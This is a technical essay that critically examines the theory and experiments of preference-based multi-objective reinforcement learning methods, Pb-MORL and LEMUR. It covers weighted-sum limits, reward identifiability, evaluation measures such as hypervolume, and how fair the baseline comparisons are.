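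Short segments can also make small reward errors hard to detect from the answers. Suppose the learned weighted reward is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. Over three steps, the difference between two segments is then wrong by at most 0.06, which would move a predicted probability of 0.5 to at most 0.515. Over an unending drive with γ = 0.99, the same error can change each policy's return by as much as 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The learner could therefore choose a policy whose true return is 2 points below the best.

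Theorem 1 also fails when an objective has zero weight. Suppose two policies have returns of (30, 10) and (30, 5). At weights (1, 0) they tie, so the procedure keeps both, although the first is safer and equally fast. Using only grid points where every weight is positive solves this.

### Where the best policy changes

Theorem 2 requires a grid fine enough that it misses no policy on the front. Mu and colleagues get this from their Assumption 4, which states that the policy optimal at any weight vector stays optimal at all weight vectors within some distance ε > 0 of it.

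Taken literally, this rules out trade-offs. Let *V*(**w**) be the highest weighted return that any policy achieves at **w**. A single policy's weighted return is linear in the weights, so if one policy stays optimal on both sides of a weighting, *V* is a straight line around that point. If this is true at every weighting, *V* has no corners and is a single straight line. A policy that is optimal at any weighting between the two ends then has a weighted return equal to *V* everywhere, so it is optimal at every weighting. With more than two objectives, the same argument works along any line through the space of weights.

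The two driving policies show where the assumption breaks down. At a speed weight of *w*₁, the fast policy is worth 10 + 20*w*₁ and the safe one 20 − 10*w*₁, so they tie at *w*₁ = 1/3. Only the fast policy is optimal if the weight is slightly higher, and only the safe one if it is slightly lower.

Mu and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the value function is continuous. *V* does approach 16.7 from both sides of 1/3, but the best policy changes abruptly there.

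Each policy on a convex front is best in some region of weights, and the grid only needs at least one point inside each region, away from the boundary. Suppose a third driving policy has a return of (22, 15) and is the best of the three for speed weights between 0.29 and 0.38. A grid with steps of 0.25 has no point in this range and misses the policy, while a grid with steps of 0.1 finds it at 0.3. Missing it would lower a user's weighted return by at most 0.67, so a policy that is easy to miss may also matter little.

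This condition can be met if the front has finitely many policies, each of which is best over a range of weightings. On a smoothly curved front, each policy may be best at only one weighting, and any finite grid of weightings approximates the front.

Envelope Q-learning draws new weights throughout training instead of using a fixed grid. Its network still has to switch policies abruptly at 1/3 and may switch a little too early or too late, but this loses little value because the two policies are worth nearly the same there.

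### From ranking segments to ranking policies

Theorem 4 links the learned reward to good behaviour. According to its proof, a reward that ranks every pair of segments as the teacher would also ranks policies correctly, because segments can be arbitrarily long. This follows when the policy and the environment are both deterministic, because each policy then produces exactly one trajectory from a given start. But on a highway with unpredictable traffic, a policy can produce many trajectories, and its value is their average.

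As Skalse and colleagues found for single rewards, two rewards can rank individual trajectories the same way but rank averages over those trajectories differently. The proof of Theorem 4 does not account for this. Suppose three trajectories have true weighted returns of 0, 1 and 3, but the learned reward gives them 0, 2 and 3. An even chance of the best and worst trajectories has an expected return of 1.5 under both rewards, which is better than the middle trajectory's true return of 1 but worse than its learned return of 2.

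This example leaves out longer segments, which the theorem can use because the agreement covers segments of every length and a segment's return is the sum of its rewards. Suppose the three outcomes can follow one another, as three ways of passing a lorry might. The teacher can then compare a segment of two middle passes with a segment of one best and one worst pass. The true totals are 2 and 3, so the teacher prefers the second segment. The learned totals are 4 and 3, so the learned reward does not agree with the teacher.

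Longer segments allow finer comparisons. Without discounting, comparing ten middle passes with *k* best and 10 − *k* worst ones shows whether a middle pass is worth more than *k*/10 of the best. Where outcomes can recur freely within a segment, agreement about all segments nearly determines the sizes of the rewards, and Theorem 4 is nearly right. The comparisons are much coarser when segments have at most ten steps.

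The repair fails when an outcome ends the episode. In the resource-gathering task of Mu and colleagues, the agent gets −1 on the first objective if an enemy kills it, and +1 on the second or third for bringing home gold or a gem. Meeting an enemy carries a 10% risk of death. If an episode ends when the agent dies or gets home, no segment within one episode contains both a death and a delivery. A segment with a death is therefore never better than any other on any objective, so a perfect teacher never has to weigh death against gold. A learned penalty of −10 for dying would fit all the teacher's answers as well as the true −1.

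The policies could be very different, though. Suppose the only route to the gold passes one enemy. At equal weights, the trip is worth (0.9 − 0.1)/3 = 0.27 with the true penalty, but (0.9 − 1)/3 = −0.03 with the learned one. The agent would refuse to fetch the gold, even though its reward ranks every pair of segments as the teacher does. Varying the weights can't fix this, because no pair compares a death with a delivery.

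Noisy answers can determine the missing sizes. If the middle trajectory is worth 1, a Bradley-Terry teacher prefers it to the worst one 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2, 88% of the time. At equal weights, this teacher would prefer a segment in which nothing happens to one with a death 58% of the time if the penalty is 1, and 97% of the time if it is 10. With enough such answers, averages are also correct, but the teacher in Pb-MORL's main experiments made no errors, so it could not provide them.

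### Compromises that no weighting selects

Even with the true rewards, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable policy. Suppose three policies have expected returns for speed and safety of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto optimal among themselves, because the third is safer than the first and faster than the second. At a speed weight of *w*₁, their scores are *w*₁, 1 − *w*₁ and 0.4. One of the first two always scores at least 0.5, so the weighted sum never selects the third.

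The agent never drives in the balanced way, whatever weights the user sets, so a user who means equal weights as a request for balance may be surprised. It chooses (1, 0) at weights (0.51, 0.49) and (0, 1) at (0.49, 0.51). At exactly equal weights the two tie, and it may choose either.

The loss may not matter if the user cares about averages over many trips. A car that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the first and second policies has an average return of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. If we count such mixtures as policies, the third policy is no longer Pareto optimal.

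A passenger who takes one trip and judges it by whichever objective went worse might see it differently, because the coin toss always gives them a trip that is entirely fast or entirely safe.

| | Worse of the two average returns | Average of the worse return on each trip |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) on every trip | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss wins if we average over trips before judging, but the steady compromise wins if we judge each trip and then average. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order, so it can't represent this passenger's concern. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that weighted sums also can't enforce a strict priority, such as a rule that speed matters only when choosing between equally safe policies.

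Yang and colleagues set up two of the standard tests in a way that cannot expose this limit. They made sure the submarine task had a convex front, and built the fruit tree so that every leaf is best under some weighting. Mu and colleagues use both tasks, and good results on them show only that the method works where a weighted sum can reach the whole front.

Theorem 3 seems to avoid the limit because it covers non-convex fronts. It uses only the unit weights, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the teacher says which of two policies is faster and which is safer. The procedure discards a policy if some other policy beats it on every objective. It keeps the policy at (0.4, 0.4) because neither of the other policies is both faster and safer.

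Ties cause a problem here as well. In the first section's example, the policy with a return of (10, 10) was a poor choice beside those with (30, 10) and (10, 20), but the procedure keeps it because each of them ties with it on one objective. Applying the full definition of Pareto optimality fixes this, and the teacher's "no preference" answers make that possible.

More importantly, Theorem 3 is about sorting policies someone has already listed. Pb-MORL finds its policies by maximising weighted sums, so it would never produce (0.4, 0.4) for the teacher to judge. The theorem shows that comparisons contain enough information to recognise such a policy, but the training algorithm can't use that information.

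### LEMUR without a weighted sum

A learner can replace the weighted sum with a formula that favours balance. Adikari and colleagues tried this on the running robot with the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the teachers' rewards from lowest to highest and gives each one half as much weight as the one before. With two teachers, the lower reward gets 2/3 of the weight and the higher one 1/3. All six policies optimised this single objective instead of six different trade-offs, and they learned about as well as with the weighted sum.

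If we treat the two numbers in the last example as two teachers' returns, the function does select the compromise, (0.4, 0.4), which scores 0.4. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.33.

However, the experiment was a mild test. With the usual profiles for this robot, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), giving 2/3 of the weight to the first teacher amounts to a speed weight of 0.53, and giving it to the second amounts to 0.47. If both networks recover the same reward, the formula only switches between these two nearly equal weightings. The result shows that LEMUR can train with a non-linear formula, but not that it found a policy that a weighted sum could not produce.

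As Adikari and colleagues write it, the formula also applies to the rewards at each step rather than to the return over a whole run. Suppose an agent pleases one teacher and then the other, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each step scores 0.33, for a total of 0.67. Two steps of (0.4, 0.4) score 0.8 in total, so the agent prefers them. If the formula were applied to the returns, taking turns would give (1, 1) and score 1, while the other two steps would give (0.8, 0.8) and score 0.8. Applying the formula at each step therefore penalises turn-taking even when it would leave both teachers better off.

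Identifying the worse-off teacher also requires rewards that are comparable between teachers. Preferences over segments of a fixed length don't determine the additive constant in each teacher's reward. Under a weighted sum, this constant doesn't affect how policies rank if all episodes have the same length. Under the Gini formula, it can change which teacher counts as worse off, and so which one the robot tries harder to please.

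## What have the experiments shown?

The main experiments on Pb-MORL and LEMUR use simulations and scripted teachers, so the experimenters know the true reward and can use it to score the trained policies or check the learned reward directly. Most of their results concern only the policies.

### What each measure tests

| Measure | How to compute it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Draw many weightings, run the agent at each one, and average the weighted true returns | Policies |
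| Hypervolume | Measure the region of true returns that the policies match or beat, starting from a reference point | Policies |
| Sparsity | Square the gaps between neighbouring policies on each objective, add them up, and divide by the number of policies minus one | Policies |
| Rank correlation | Order individual steps by learned reward and by true reward, and compare the two orders | Reward |
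| Trajectory alignment coefficient | Order whole runs by learned return and by true return, both discounted, and compare the two orders | Reward |

The first three measures can respond very differently to the same change, as the driving policies from earlier sections show. With returns of (30, 10) and (10, 20) and a reference point of (0, 0), the fast and safe policies have a hypervolume of 400 and a sparsity of 500. Their expected utility is 21.67 if the agent always runs the better policy for the given weights. Adding the third policy, (22, 15), raises the hypervolume by 15%, to 460, and cuts the sparsity to 129. Expected utility rises only to 21.70, because the new policy is best for few weightings, and only slightly better there. A learner can therefore have a poor hypervolume because it misses compromises that would hardly help any user.

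Low sparsity counts as good because it suggests that the policies are evenly spread. But two nearly identical policies would also have a sparsity near zero, so Adikari and colleagues advise reading sparsity together with hypervolume.

The two reward measures range from −1 to 1. The trajectory alignment coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that both rewards rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.8 means that both rewards rank nine pairs in ten in the same order.

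A perfect rank correlation does not guarantee a correct reward, because two rewards can give single steps the same order but sums of steps different orders, as in the last section's example. Adikari and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that preferences determine a reward only up to changes that keep its order. That would be true if a perfect teacher compared single steps, but their teachers compare sums over fifty steps, which gives more information about the reward. Adikari and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation, which penalises errors in the relative sizes of the rewards.

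### Pb-MORL on five tasks

Mu and colleagues compare Pb-MORL with an oracle that runs envelope Q-learning on the true reward. Their scripted teacher never makes a mistake. They present the results as training curves over five runs that differ only in their random seeds.

| Task | Objectives | Segment length | Expected utility compared with the oracle | Hypervolume compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
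| Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure, time | 7 | Comparable | Not discussed |
| Fruit Tree | Six nutrients | 6 | Equal | Higher |
| Resource Gathering | Survival, gold, gem | 10 | Near the optimum | Weaker |
| Energy storage | Electricity cost, number of discharges | 10 | Higher | Equal |
| Highway | Speed, right-hand lane, collisions | 3 and 6 | Higher | Higher |

The first three are standard small benchmarks. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the submarine moves on a 10 × 11 grid with ten treasures. Mu and colleagues designed the energy task themselves. At each step, the agent sees the stored energy, the renewable supply, the demand and the market price, and decides how much to charge or discharge. One reward penalises the cost of buying electricity, and the other subtracts a point for each discharge, because frequent discharging shortens the system's life. (The printed formula for the cost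 has no minus sign, presumably a slip.)

These results show that error-free comparisons under stated weights can replace the true reward on small tasks with up to six objectives. They don't show how many comparisons are needed, since Mu and colleagues did not vary the number of labels.

Resource Gathering is the exception. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was imprecise in rare situations because returns in this task are only 0 or ±1. Death could be one of those situations, since even a perfect teacher's answers may leave the learned penalty for it much too large, as the last section explained. An agent that overestimated the penalty would avoid some of the risky routes to the gold or the gem, which would shrink the hypervolume. Comparing the learned penalty with the true −1 would test this explanation, but no one seems to have done this.

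### Can a learned reward be better than the true one?

Mu and colleagues report that Pb-MORL outperforms the oracle on the energy and highway tasks, and take this as a sign that preferences can guide an agent better than the task's own reward.

The scripted teacher computes every label from the true reward, so the labels cannot contain any information about the task that this reward lacks. The experimenters also score both agents by the true reward, so no agent can have a higher expected utility than one that maximises the true weighted return at every weighting. If Pb-MORL beats the oracle, the oracle has not found the best policies, and Pb-MORL's advantage must come from optimisation (or from chance, with only five seeds).

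On Fruit Tree, no method could exceed the hypervolume of an oracle that chose correctly at every weighting. Every leaf of the tree is best at some weighting, so the oracle would find the whole Pareto front.

Mu and colleagues give a different explanation for each task. For energy storage, they argue that randomness and complicated dynamics make the true reward hard to optimise directly, and that preferences are a more flexible guide. In the highway task, the oracle improves at first, then gets much worse and recovers slowly. They think it concentrates on speed, learns to drive aggressively, and has to explore again once collisions significantly reduce its reward. They say that comparisons emphasise relative merits, such as those of safe over aggressive overtaking, and that continued feedback keeps correcting the reward.

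Their account of what goes wrong for the oracle may well be right. But it is a claim about optimisation, and the experiments don't show that comparisons were the remedy. A learned reward could make training easier in at least two other ways:

- *It may give earlier warning.* The true collision reward is −1 at the moment of the crash and 0 at every other step. A reward fitted to whole segments spreads the blame over the steps before the crash, so the agent may find out sooner that close following is dangerous.
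- *It may have a more convenient size.* A perfect teacher's answers leave the overall scale of the rewards open, and a Q-network with a fixed learning rate can learn faster at one scale than at another.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues saw a similar effect with a single reward. Their simulated robots, trained with 1,400 scripted comparisons, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high reward. LEMUR's policies for the running robot also match or slightly exceed those of its own oracle.

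A control experiment could separate the explanations. One could fit the same network to the true return of each segment instead of to comparisons, so that its step rewards add up to that return. A second agent would then train on this reward, with the same schedule of refitting and relabelling. If it also beat the oracle, comparisons would not be the cause. If only Pb-MORL did, one could rescale the true reward to the size of Pb-MORL's learned reward and train the oracle again. Training the highway oracle for longer than 200,000 steps would also be informative, because it was still recovering from its decline at that point.

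### LEMUR on four tasks

Adikari and colleagues test LEMUR on four harder control tasks, with two scripted teachers in each and five seeds. A lunar lander has four objectives, a hopping robot has three (speed, height and energy), and the running robot has two. A robot arm that closes a drawer also has two (progress on the task and low effort). For both teachers on all four tasks, LEMUR comes closer than any competing method to its oracle, which is the same learner trained on the teachers' true utilities.

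The score behind this result has two weaknesses. After every three episodes, Adikari and colleagues record the best return for each teacher among the last nine training episodes. If returns are normally distributed, the best of nine is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an erratic method scores higher than a steady one with the same mean. The two teachers' best returns may also come from different policies, so a set with one specialist for each teacher could score well without containing any policy that compromises between them.

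Applying the Gini formula from the last section to whole runs avoids the latter problem, because it scores both teachers on the same run. LEMUR's best compromise on the running robot scores 4,886 (standard deviation 412 over seeds), and Pb-MORL's scores 3,313 (standard deviation 929).

Two simpler agents made almost no progress on any task. One maximised the average of the teachers' learned rewards, and the other maximised a single reward fitted to all their answers. Adikari and colleagues conclude that combining conflicting rewards into one number degrades learning. The averaging agent's failure is hard to explain that way, because each LEMUR policy also maximises a single weighted sum of rewards. On the running robot, the averaging agent had almost the same goal as LEMUR's middle policies. It may have failed because it could not learn from other policies' experience, or because its settings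 were tuned for LEMUR's population of six.

The closest competitor is Pb-MORL. The table gives means and standard deviations over seeds.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| Hopping robot | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
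| Running robot | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
| Closing a drawer | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

LEMUR clearly outperforms Pb-MORL on the hopping robot, where its hypervolume is about 60% larger. On the other three tasks, the difference is within one standard deviation, and Pb-MORL has the higher mean on two. LEMUR's policies are more evenly spread on average, but this difference is large compared with the variation between runs only on the hopping robot.

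Hypervolume seems to be a poor indicator of whether the arm closes the drawer. FPbRL, which trains one policy to maximise a fairness formula, has a mean hypervolume of 2.90 million on this task, also higher than LEMUR's, but its arm never closes the drawer. LEMUR comes closest to the oracle's success rate.

### Was it a fair test of Pb-MORL?

Adikari and colleagues re-implemented Pb-MORL inside LEMUR's own training loop. Their version receives the same answers and exploration data as LEMUR and, except on the lander, uses the same optimiser with six policies. This makes the comparison cleaner, but on three of the four tasks they did not test the complete published method. This appears to be the only rerun of Pb-MORL by another group, and it includes none of the five original tasks.

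The baseline also fits a single reward model to two teachers' answers, although Mu and colleagues designed the method for one teacher. Adikari and colleagues attribute its weaker results to contradictions between the answers. But the answers are consistent once the learner takes the recorded weights into account, as discussed earlier, so pooling them should help.

The pooled reward is about as accurate as LEMUR's on the running robot but much worse on the hopping robot. The baseline may make too little use of the weights and so learn something like one compromise reward for both teachers. That would do little harm on the running robot, where the profiles are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and more on the hopping robot, where they are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). But this can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline is also much worse on the drawer task, which has the same profiles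 as the running robot. The baseline also uses LEMUR's reward-learning settings, which may not suit a pooled model.

The description of the baseline also leaves some doubt about its data. According to one passage, each teacher answers questions under its own fixed weights, "exactly as in LEMUR", but LEMUR draws new weights for every question.

### How accurate are the learned rewards?

Adikari and colleagues also compare the learned rewards directly with the true ones, on three of the four tasks.

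| Task | Measure | LEMUR | Pb-MORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | Rank correlation | 0.945 | 0.512 | 0.648 |
| | Trajectory alignment | 0.856 | 0.343 | 0.933 |
| Running robot | Rank correlation | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.512 |
| | Trajectory alignment | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| Closing a drawer | Rank correlation | 0.520 | 0.231 | 0.085 |
| | Trajectory alignment | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.167 |

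LEMUR's learned reward for the hopping robot is very accurate step by step, and its ordinary correlation with the true reward is also high, at 0.951. For the drawer task, its trajectory alignment is 0.347, which means that it orders two runs correctly only about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. The runs may be hard to order because they come from policies that behave alike. LEMUR still learned the task better than its competitors.

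FPbRL has the best trajectory alignment on the hopping robot, despite a much lower rank correlation than LEMUR's. Adikari and colleagues think its reward orders whole behaviours consistently even though it is poorly calibrated for single steps. FPbRL's lead in alignment may be smaller than it looks. If each ranking covers one run from each of six policies, there are 15 pairs per teacher. FPbRL's score of 0.933 would then mean one wrong pair out of 30 across the two teachers, and LEMUR's 0.856 would mean about two.

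The drawer figures for Pb-MORL all have a reported standard deviation of 0.000 across seeds. Independent training runs rarely agree that closely, so the figures may come from a single run.

### Noise, conflict and more teachers

In the noise test by Adikari and colleagues, LEMUR's returns on the running robot held up fairly well at flip rates of up to 15%, while Pb-MORL's fell. Random flips are a mild form of error because they are equally likely for easy and difficult pairs, whereas people presumably make more of their mistakes on the difficult ones. At a flip rate of 15%, the best prediction for any pair without a tie is 0.85 or 0.15, however large the true margin.

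LEMUR also works when the teachers disagree more strongly. When the profiles for the running robot were set further apart, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it reached more than 90% of the oracle's return for both teachers, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. On the hopping robot, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the usual profiles and 86–97% with more strongly opposed ones.

With three and four teachers on the running robot, the policies again stayed close to the oracle's. The robot still has only two objectives, speed and control effort, although Adikari and colleagues describe this as scaling to more objectives. Each additional teacher adds another weighting of the same two rewards. The test shows that LEMUR can train more reward models side by side, but not that it can separate more unknown objectives, which would require more independent weightings.

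### Has anyone checked the components one by one?

A user who sets weights on speed and safety needs the learned speed reward to measure speed and the learned safety reward to measure safety. Neither group of researchers reports testing this directly.

To measure LEMUR's accuracy, Adikari and colleagues multiply the learned reward vector by each teacher's profile, compare this combined score with the teacher's true utility, and average over teachers. Errors in the components can cancel in the combined score. Suppose a teacher has profile (0.6, 0.4), and the learner adds 2 to the speed reward and subtracts 3 from the effort reward at every step in which the robot crouches. The combined score does not change, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, and the rank correlation would remain perfect.

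In the test without weight conditioning, described earlier, LEMUR's policies improved steadily for both teachers even though there was no separate speed reward. LEMUR can therefore produce good compromises without recovering a separate speed reward, so its good policies are not evidence about the reward components.

Pb-MORL's results provide better, though indirect, evidence. Mu and colleagues average expected utility over uniformly drawn weightings. With two objectives, a fifth of these weightings put more than 0.9 of the weight on one objective. An agent with a badly wrong speed reward would drive badly at many of those weightings, which would lower its expected utility. The learned components are therefore probably accurate enough for choosing good policies on Deep Sea Treasure and the energy task.

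This evidence is much weaker for Fruit Tree. With six objectives, only about six weightings in 100,000 put more than 0.9 of the weight on a single nutrient, and fewer than one in five put more than half on one. Mu and colleagues also plot the front that Pb-MORL found beside the oracle's, and the two look similar. But the plot reduces six dimensions to two by summing the first three nutrients on one axis and the last three on the other, so it could look right even if the learner mistook protein for carbohydrates.

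Drago and colleagues published the only component-by-component comparison of learned and true rewards. Their synthetic expert gives four kinds of answer and receives no weights. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. One objective rewards it for being in the bottom-right square, another rewards it for being near the top row, and a third penalises squares next to an obstacle. They fitted the rewards to 5,000 answers, repeated this ten times, and plotted the average learned reward for each square beside the true one.

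With only the first two objectives, the maps nearly match, apart from a constant. With all three, part of the obstacle penalty appears in the maps for the other two objectives, and the map for the top row shows a positive reward in the bottom-right square. This mixing is consistent with the rotations the theory allows with three objectives. A single run may have larger errors than the maps show, since each run can have a different rotation and averaging the runs would partly cancel the errors.

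Drago and colleagues also helped the learner in this example by setting the expert's sensitivity to conflict to its true value, which a learner would not normally know, and by matching the learned objectives to the true ones before averaging. They present the example as an illustration and leave a thorough evaluation for later.

When the weights are stated, the mixing should disappear once the questions cover three independent weightings and the teacher's noise follows the Bradley-Terry model. Testing this prediction on the same grid would take little compute, since all of these runs fitted on a laptop.
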